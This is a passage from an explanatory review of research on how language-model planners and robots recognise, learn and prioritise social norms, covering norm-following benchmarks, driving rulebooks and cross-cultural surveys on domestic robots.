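In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scene, the planner can reach an ordinary goal with or without breaking a norm. One task is to get to a bin across the road, with a zebra crossing in view. Another is to collect a toy bear from a pickup point where people are queuing. The planner receives a first-person view with each object numbered, and chooses from a fixed list of actions such as speaking to someone, taking an object or waiting.

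The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each was tested on every scene under three conditions: the goal alone, the goal with a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and the goal with the specific rule, in this case to use the crosswalk. Scoring covered the whole sequence of actions, so a planner that reached the bin but crossed in the wrong place still failed on the norm.

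| Share of all trials | Goal only | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the norm | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Followed the norm and reached the goal | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Followed the norm but missed the goal | 4.4% | 9.4% | 13.2% |
| Failed mainly by missing the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Failed mainly by not reconciling norm and goal | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

Without a reminder of the norm, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, and in nearly half of all trials (779 of 1,650) they reached it but broke the norm. They never put the mop back after cleaning the floor or washed the bowl after eating. They probably stopped too early, because both duties arise only after the goal is reached and the planners decide when the task is finished. With the rule stated, compliance rose to 50.0% for the mop and 42.7% for the bowl.

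The last two rows of the table depend on another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which sorted the failures by cause. One of the researchers checked 120 of its labels while able to see them, and agreed with 97. The third row does not depend on these labels, and its result is consistent with the last two rows. Once the planners knew the rule, they were three times as likely to follow the norm but miss the goal.

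The clearest case is a task in which a lost visitor has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the planner both complied and asked for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials with the rule stated, the planner interrupted nobody but also failed to ask for directions, although someone else was free to help.

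Zhao and colleagues also compared different kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro as the planner. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a collection of more than 150,000 raised compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Giving it a written description of the relevant parts of the scene raised compliance to 67.1%, almost as much as stating the rule (70.4%). They conclude that the planner mainly has difficulty picking out the relevant evidence and needs general knowledge about norms less.

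That is plausible, but the comparison favours the descriptions. For a task set near a bedroom, the description includes an instruction to consider whether to go in, which comes close to stating the norm. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant. The researchers also trained a small model to write similar hints from the image. This raised compliance to 50.2%, but the training images covered the same eleven tasks, so the model had already learned which norms to look for.

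People could also disagree about some of the norms. In the bedroom task, a friend asks the planner to help find his ball, and going into the bedroom to fetch it counts as a violation. Some people might take the request as permission to enter, but the paper includes no human scores to show how many would.

### Learning a norm that nobody states

A model could have read about zebra crossings in its training data, so *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms that the model has to learn during the test. The model enters a grid-based café as a newcomer, where every agent is subject to one hidden norm. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step. The model has 200 steps to act, watch the others and write down its best guess at the norm. It then carries out new tasks using its final guess, which it can no longer revise.

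The norms come in four families. Access norms restrict where agents may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave through the left door. Procedure norms restrict how or when an agent moves, for example by allowing moves only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, and allocation norms assign shared resources, such as seats, which might be assigned by shirt colour. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the newcomer completed its task without violating any norm.

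| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Best human attempt | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |

Four smaller models scored 3.3% or less. The larger models' scores dropped only slightly in buildings with an unfamiliar layout, so what they had learned was not tied to the café.

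The human row shows that people can solve the task, but it does not measure how well a typical person does, because Li and colleagues report only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was no longer guessing, so its main difficulty was finding the norm. At the zebra crossing, it also had an advantage over the planners because it was instructed to look for a norm and told that violations carry a penalty.

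The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after permitted behaviour. Yet permitted behaviour is very informative here, because every violation brings an immediate X, so a single unpunished move refutes the belief that such moves are forbidden. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model dropped the belief only when one of its own moves received an X for a different reason. A parcel robot that learned this way would have to wake the person sleeping in the bedroom before it learned to stay out.

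Claude Opus 5 also made the opposite error, guessing rules that did not exist. By another model's count, these made up 43% of the rules in its final guesses and included a ban on entering certain areas around a queue. Training helped only a little. It raised a small model's score from 0% to 13.7% on norms it had not seen in training, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

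### Deciding which driving rules are relevant

Models can also judge someone else's conduct. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, use a model to decide which of seven driving rules are relevant to a scene. The rules cover collisions, time to collision, lane keeping, driving direction, the drivable area, progress and comfort. As in a rulebook, ordinary code computes how well the car did on each rule, here from 0 to 1. In simplified form, the grade is

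grade = Σ_*m* *g*_*m* *w*_*m* *s*_*m* / Σ_*m* *g*_*m* *w*_*m*

where *s*_*m* is the score on rule *m*, *w*_*m* is its fixed weight, and *g*_*m* is 1 if the model considers the rule relevant and 0 if not. Suppose a car leaves its lane to pass a stopped truck and scores 0.2 for lane keeping, 1 for progress and 1 for comfort, all with equal weight. Counting all three rules gives 2.2/3, or about 0.73. Without lane keeping, the grade is 1.

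To train the model, Sun and colleagues collected 33,577 two-second clips from drives in which human drivers had scored badly on the rules. Annotators judged only whether the driving was reasonable, and the researchers inferred from those judgments which rules were relevant. They treated a rule as irrelevant if the annotators accepted driving that scored below a set threshold on that rule, and as relevant otherwise.

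On 1,083 test clips, the larger version of the system ranked a random reasonable clip above a random unreasonable one 78.9% of the time. A standard method that always counts every rule did so 57.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Taking the scene into account brings the grades closer to people's judgments.

Like the yes-or-no answers about queues, the inferred labels do not distinguish a rule that does not apply from one that something else outweighs. Lane rules still matter beside a stopped truck. Annotators accepted a driver who crossed a double yellow line to get past one, but rejected another who stayed in the oncoming lane too long. Once the system sets the lane rules aside, they no longer penalise a long detour more than a short one, so the system must switch a rule back on to mark the long detour down for its position.

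### How little the tests show about priority

These three tests measure activation, and none requires a model to choose between two norms. In the scenes by Zhao and colleagues, a plan that satisfies both the goal and the norm always exists. In NormGym, only one norm holds at a time. A violation loses 20 points and the newcomer's two goals earn 10 each, so breaking the norm never produces a net gain. DriveJudge switches rules on and off but keeps their weights fixed.

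*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) includes some conflicts in SNIC, a test of working out which object a speaker means. For example, someone in a kitchen asks for a mug, and there is one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. If the speaker is about to serve drinks, the clean mug is the obvious choice, but if the task is cleaning up, the speaker probably means a dirty one. The researchers showed 120 such scenes to 210 people, kept the 51 in which the expected object won or tied for the most votes, and generated 9,000 variants from them.

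Twelve models chose the expected object 44.1% of the time on average. Most were small, and all were older than the leading models in the tests above. When the prompt also listed the norms, the average rose to 70.5%, and GPT-4.1's score rose from 59.6% to 99.6%. Again, this result is mainly about activation, because the task determines which norm applies.

Two of the nine categories concern conflicts, such as whether a robot that is tidying up should deal with a hazard before a dirty item. People did not agree much on these, so a model that departs from the answer key may not be wrong. In one category, 37.0% of answers named only the expected object and another 44.4% named it along with others. In the other category, the figures were 31.1% and 40.0%. These results come from only eight scenes, which the researchers had kept because the expected object did well in people's answers.

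GPT-4.1's score when the norms were listed in its prompt means it made at most 36 errors in 9,000 scenes, so it must have matched the answer key in nearly all of the 2,000 conflict scenes. But these norms include instructions to put hazards first, so a model can match the key by following that ranking without judging the priority itself.

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, deal with priority more directly. They simulate pedestrians and drivers in a small town, with a language model behind each, and have them assess when breaking a traffic rule is legitimate. An agent first gives the situation five scores from 1 to 100, for the risk of breaking the rule, how far others are obeying it, what others expect, the benefit of a violation and its legitimacy. The legitimacy score depends on three questions:

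- Would obeying the rule cause real harm?
- Is the violation no larger than it needs to be?
- Is there really no permitted way to achieve the same thing?

If the legitimacy score is below the agent's threshold, the prompt instructs the model to obey the rule, however large the benefit of breaking it. In one example, an agent fleeing a fire gives crossing on red a legitimacy score of 78 and crosses. The next day, with no fire, the score at the same crossing is 18 and the agent waits. The emergency excuses only the violation it makes necessary, so an agent running from the fire still leaves an unattended bicycle alone.

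The threshold depends on the agent's personality and is higher for cautious characters. Two agents could therefore agree on how legitimate a violation is and still act differently. That suits a simulation of a varied population, but the designer of a real robot would have to choose one threshold and justify it.

Human evaluators rated these agents as more plausible than agents without the extra steps. Plausibility is a poor check on legitimacy, because it is also plausible that a driver who is late for work would run a red light. The ratings do not establish that people would accept the violations that the agents accept, or set the cutoff at the same score.

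A direct test of priority would keep two norms in force and change one feature that ought to reverse their order. In the kitchen example, a model would see the fire with the child beside the stove, and then the same fire with the child at the window. It should get credit only for acting correctly in both scenes, since a model that always moved the child first would be right in one without considering the child's position. The researchers would first have to ask people about both scenes, and drop the pair if people disagreed as much as they did about the hazards.

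## Whether priorities carry over to new settings

A household robot may learn from its owners to move a child before fighting a fire if the child is close to the flames. Later it may work in a garage, for a family in another country, or in a kitchen where a guest is cooking. Designers cannot survey people about every setting, so they need to know when priorities learned in one setting predict people's judgements in another.

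### Four kinds of transfer

| Transfer | Example | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| To a new combination of known features | A guest cooks, but the robot has only ever seen the owner cook | The priorities predict how people rank the norms in scenarios left out of the training data |
| To a new place or task | A robot trained in a home starts work in a workshop | They predict judgements about the workshop almost as well as priorities learned there |
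| To another population | A designer uses American answers for a robot in China | They predict Chinese answers about as well as those of new American participants |
| From humans to robots | A robot follows the norms for a human housekeeper | People rank the norms the same way whichever of the two is acting |

A percentage of correct predictions is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose a default ranking predicts 70% of people's choices about the workshop, and priorities learned in the workshop predict 85%. If priorities learned in the home predict 82%, they provide 12 of the 15 percentage points that could be gained by learning in the workshop. If they predict only 65%, the designer should use the default ranking. No method should be expected to reach 100%, because people in the kidney studies sometimes contradicted their own earlier choices.

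The test also needs cases in which the right order of the norms reverses. Without them, a fixed ranking could get a perfect score.

### New combinations of known features

Krishnamoorthy's context tree sorts scenarios by one feature at a time, but it may not contain every combination the robot meets. The robot could stop where the match fails and use the average ratings stored there. Krishnamoorthy thinks this can activate the wrong norms, so he prefers to replace the unfamiliar value with the most similar one in the tree. In his example, the robot has seen the owner cooking in the kitchen but never a guest. The program finds that the owner is the closest match to the guest, follows the owner's branch, and applies the norms for the owner cooking.

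It measures closeness with SimRank, which counts two things as similar if they occur in similar company. The program draws a graph with a node for each value of each feature, such as "guest", "kitchen" and "cooking", and links two values when they appear in the same scenario. A value's similarity to itself is 1. For two different values *a* and *b*, it is

s(*a*, *b*) = *C* / (|I(*a*)| × |I(*b*)|) × Σ_*i* Σ_*j* s(I_*i*(*a*), I_*j*(*b*))

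where I(*a*) is the set of values linked to *a*, |I(*a*)| is the size of that set, and *C* is a constant between 0 and 1. The similarity of *a* and *b* is therefore *C* times the average similarity between their neighbours. Because the formula refers to itself, a program can start with 0 for all pairs of different values and recalculate until the numbers settle.

Suppose the owner is linked to the kitchen, the living room, cooking and talking, the guest to the living room and talking, and the child to the bedroom and playing. The owner has four neighbours and the guest has two, so there are eight pairs, two of which match. With *C* = 0.8, the first pass gives the owner and the guest a similarity of 0.8 × 2/8 = 0.2. The child and the guest share no neighbours, so their similarity on this pass is 0, and the owner is the better match for the guest.

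These links record where people go and what they do there, which may have little to do with how the robot should treat them. The survey in *Perceptions of domestic robots’ normative behavior across cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019) supplied the tree's ratings. Two of its ten norms, following the owner's commands and maximising the owner's interest, concern only the owner. If the guest runs out of rice and tells the robot to order more with the owner's card, a robot that treats the guest as the owner has a norm to obey.

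The method as described also sets no minimum similarity for a match. If the robot has only seen the owner cooking, it will treat a child who turns on the stove as the owner, because the tree has no other branch to follow. A designer could set a minimum and have the robot ask someone when no match reaches it. The method also needs some record of the guest from other scenarios. A plumber on a first visit has no links, so the program cannot compare the plumber with anyone.

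Krishnamoorthy illustrates the substitution but does not test it. To test it, researchers could remove all the scenarios with a certain combination of features, predict their ratings by substitution, and compare the predictions with the ratings people gave. Substitution would be worth using only if it predicted those ratings more accurately than the stored averages.

Driving research does have a test on situations left out of training. It uses Reasonable Crowd, the dataset Chang and colleagues used to reorder their rulebook. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, built from 576 simulated drives through 92 scenarios. Its 65 annotators compared 1,682 pairs of drives, making 40,560 judgements about which drive was more reasonable.

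Helou and colleagues trained several models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, with no scenario in both parts. The models' only input was how much the two drives in each pair violated 14 rules. The researchers compared these models with a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data. The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked, so they ranked those with a small decision tree trained on the data.

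The table shows how often each method agreed with the consensus. The first column measures agreement among the annotators as the difference between the two sides' votes divided by the total number of votes. For example, a split of 10 to 4 gives 6/14, or about 0.43.

| Agreement among annotators | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 180 | 57.4% | 54.3% | 60.9% |
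| 0.2 to 0.4 | 146 | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 325 | 72.4% | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 268 | 75.4% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 763 | 86.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |

Logistic regression gives each rule one weight for all scenarios. On unseen scenarios, its overall accuracy was within the margin of error of the experts' rulebook, and the random forest's accuracy came close to the median annotator's. Priorities learned in some scenarios can therefore carry over to others on similar roads, though in the closest cases the predictions are not much better than guessing.

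A model with good average accuracy can still make serious errors in rare cases. One pair compares a drive in which the car hits a pedestrian with one in which it hits another vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the vehicle collision, but logistic regression and the random forest both selected the pedestrian collision. The rulebook cannot make this mistake because it ranks collisions with pedestrians as the worst violation.

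The rulebook also has a weakness, because any violation of a higher rule outweighs a violation of a lower one, regardless of size. In another pair of drives, one strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road and the other passes much too close to a vehicle on the right. All 14 annotators preferred the first drive, but the rulebook ranks the second higher because driving on the correct side is the higher rule. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

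Chang and colleagues fitted a separate priority order to each of the 92 scenarios, so a new scenario has no order. To get one, a designer needs a model that predicts priorities from features of the situation. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) describes such a model. It estimates how drivers trade safety against progress in various traffic situations, then fits a regression tree that predicts this trade-off in new situations.

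### A new place or task

Traffic laws in different states and countries have a lot in common, so Censi and colleagues suggest writing one base rulebook and adapting it to each jurisdiction. They allow three kinds of change:

- ranking two rules that the base rulebook leaves unranked
- merging rules of equal rank into one, for example as a weighted sum
- adding a new rule below all the others

They prove that none of these changes reverses a preference in the base rulebook. In the earlier blocked-lane example, one country could rank clearance above lane keeping and another could do the opposite, but stopping behind the obstacle would still be the worst option in both. The stricter rulebooks of Xiao and colleagues leave no pairs unranked, so a local authority would have none to settle.

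Merging two rules lets each jurisdiction choose how much weight to give one relative to the other. In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car has to change lanes before a junction, but a parked vehicle is in the way. They merge a rule against changing lanes close to the junction with a rule against sharp turns, and the weight on the sharp-turn rule determines which path the car takes.

The guarantee is less useful when a local law has to rank high. Suppose a country requires cars to wait behind a school bus while children get off. Under the base rulebook, a car should pass an obstacle to avoid getting stuck. If the country adds its law at the bottom, the law only breaks ties, so cars will pass the bus. Adding it at the top makes cars wait but reverses a preference in the base rulebook. The designers could instead include the law in the base rulebook and give it a violation score of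 0 wherever it does not apply. The countries would then share one order but score violations differently, and the proof does not cover differences in scoring.

It is unclear how much of the priority order different places could share. Censi and colleagues hold that only the top priority, the safety of people, is beyond debate. They propose that national or global regulations, set after public discussion, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, and that manufacturers should decide the rest. Their proposal is about who should decide, so it is not evidence that people everywhere agree on the core priorities.

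Writing the remaining order by hand soon becomes impractical as the number of rules grows. Helou and colleagues point out that *n* rules have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 91 for their 14 rules. A full rulebook of about 200 rules would have 19,900 pairs, although grouping the rules reduces the work.

Reasonable Crowd has one urban and one suburban map, so researchers could train a model on one and test it on the other to help show whether learned priorities carry over to new places. This test would be limited because the scenarios have no traffic lights, stop signs, bicycles or bad weather, and every annotator had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America.

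Recordings of real drivers cover more countries, but the behavior they capture reflects local rules as well as drivers' priorities. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) infers drivers' preferences from their behavior at roundabouts. Inside the roundabout, where drivers had the right of way, 46% followed what the paper calls an egoistic policy, and the mix of driving styles there was similar in two countries. The paper concludes that preferences vary with the right of way, traffic rules and culture. A driver who gives way at a yield sign may be no more considerate than one who drives on where there is no sign, so designers should compare countries on roads with the same rules.

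A new task can change which values matter as well as how they rank. In *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (2021), the same people rated values once in general and once for health apps. Some chose completely different values for the apps, and others ranked the same values differently. The study was preliminary, but it casts doubt on using a general questionnaire to set priorities for a particular product.

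Some of the values people name are specific to a task, while others apply more widely. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), people discussing AI in research often mentioned scientific integrity and reliability, and less often the replicability of studies. They also named personal values they wanted to uphold beyond research, such as sustainability, care and respect. A robot that moved from a laboratory to a kitchen could perhaps still apply respect, but replicability would be of little use there. It also would not have learned in the laboratory how to prioritize between a child's safety and a fire.

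Some items on value lists are so specific that they barely count as values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) uses answers from a public consultation on energy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The original list of values includes cooperation, which could matter almost anywhere, and "necessity", which means that sustainable energy requires certain technical steps. The researchers dropped necessity because it was not a well-formulated value and could not be compared with the others.

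Researchers could use the queue study's existing data to run a test across places. The published models were trained on other people's answers to the same stories, but a new model could be trained on the deli and bathroom stories and tested on the airport ones. If ratings of harm and of what would happen if everyone cut in also predicted the airport answers, that would suggest that people's reasons carry over even when their verdicts differ. NormGym comes close to such a test, and its models did only slightly worse in unfamiliar buildings, but they had to find a single norm rather than rank several.

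### Another population

The survey of domestic robots by Li and colleagues compares Americans, recruited on Mechanical Turk, with people in mainland China, recruited on a similar platform called Wjx. After excluding careless and incomplete answers, the researchers had 301 American and 435 Chinese participants. Each read 15 scenarios in which norms conflicted, and rated two or three possible robot actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Details varied at random between participants, such as whether a guest's allergy was slight or severe.

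The researchers published results for six scenarios. The table shows average ratings for five of them, leaving out some of the options.

| Scenario | What the robot does | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Enters at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Someone asks what it thinks of an outfit | Answers honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
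| | Answers tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupts and tells everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Does nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| A grocery order lacks payment details | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Looks up past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |
| Someone approaches on the wrong side of a hallway | Keeps to the right | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| | Moves over to accommodate them | 5.61 | 4.64 |

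In both countries, people wanted the robot to ask for the payment details, to give way in the hallway and, in the allergy scenario, to take a third option and tell only the owner. Americans preferred that it enter the bathroom at once and be honest about the outfit, while Chinese participants preferred that it knock and be tactful. A robot that took its priorities from the American answers would therefore make the choice preferred in China in three of these five scenarios. That proportion may not hold for the survey's other scenarios, because Li and colleagues chose to report their most informative findings.

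Combining the two countries' data can hide such differences. Li and colleagues write that people valued safety and privacy equally in the bathroom scenario, but the averages favored safety in one country and privacy in the other.

Differences in age and gender, rather than culture, may explain some of the gap. The Chinese participants were younger (30.9 years on average, compared with 40.6 for the Americans), and 64% of them were women, compared with 51% of the Americans. The published comparisons do not adjust for age or gender. People in the two countries may also use a seven-point scale differently, although that would not easily explain why the order of two actions reversed.

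The difference over allergies may come from differing beliefs about danger. Li and colleagues note that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. If this explains the ratings, both groups may rank safety above table manners and disagree only about how much danger the guest is in. A designer should then keep the order of the norms and tell the robot how serious the allergy is. But if Chinese participants would let a guest in known danger eat the dish to avoid interrupting, the order would have to change. Asking participants how dangerous they think the food is would help show whether the groups differ in their beliefs about danger or in their priorities.

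Countries can also differ in which features of the context matter. Chinese participants rated honesty about an outfit at 4.16 when it belonged to the robot's owner, 4.20 when it belonged to a friend and 5.61 when it belonged to a stranger. The relationship made no significant difference among American participants. A robot in China could therefore safely treat a friend, but not a stranger, as it would the owner when judging outfits. A substitution rule that works in one country may be wrong in another.

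The effect of some features did carry over. Participants in both countries were less willing to have the robot keep to the right in the hallway if the person approaching was elderly or disabled. A designer might therefore reuse what the robot has learned about how a feature changes a priority, and ask people in the new country only about the priority's starting level.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected a larger dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about abstract values and said which values should take priority in concrete situations involving, for example, family or work. The questionnaires predicted the concrete priorities only weakly, and the order of two values could reverse from one topic to another. Priorities were more alike across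 situations within the same community and topic, so Yao and colleagues think these priorities might be reusable in related contexts.

They also found that their estimates of a culture's values shifted when they used another culture's answers, or those of only some groups within the culture. However, the dataset may exaggerate how much cultures differ in everyday situations, because the researchers used language models to keep questions on which cultures' answers diverged. Participants then answered only the questions they had rated as culturally distinctive.

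### From humans to robots

Li and colleagues asked only about robots, so their results do not show whether people would apply the same priorities to a human helper. In the sixth scenario they report, the robot has witnessed an accident for which its owner may be responsible. Participants' average ratings were 5.40 for providing evidence only if the owner says so, 4.71 for always telling the truth, and 3.95 for providing evidence only if it helps the owner. Many of them might object if a human housekeeper kept quiet on an employer's orders. If so, a robot that learned its priorities from judgements about housekeepers would be more honest than these participants want.

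Priorities in the bathroom may also differ between a robot and a human housekeeper. A person who runs into a fire risks their life, while a robot risks only damage. Some owners may mind a robot seeing them undressed less than a housekeeper, and others may mind it more because the robot has a camera.

To test whether people apply the same norms to robots as to humans, researchers could give everyone the same scenarios and decide at random whether the helper is a robot or a human. They should first describe the two as equally able to help and equally safe from the fire. Otherwise, people might answer differently for the robot because of what they think it can do, not which norms they think it should follow. Researchers should then vary ability and safety separately.

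Running this experiment in both countries would also help explain the survey results. Li and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants see robots as more autonomous, while Americans see them as machines that should follow set rules and their owner's commands. Americans rated entering the bathroom at once 0.79 points higher than Chinese participants did. If the gap were the same for a human housekeeper, it would probably reflect different views of privacy and emergencies. If the gap disappeared, the two countries would differ in what they expect of robots, and a designer could not predict each country's answers about robots from how it ranks the same norms for people.
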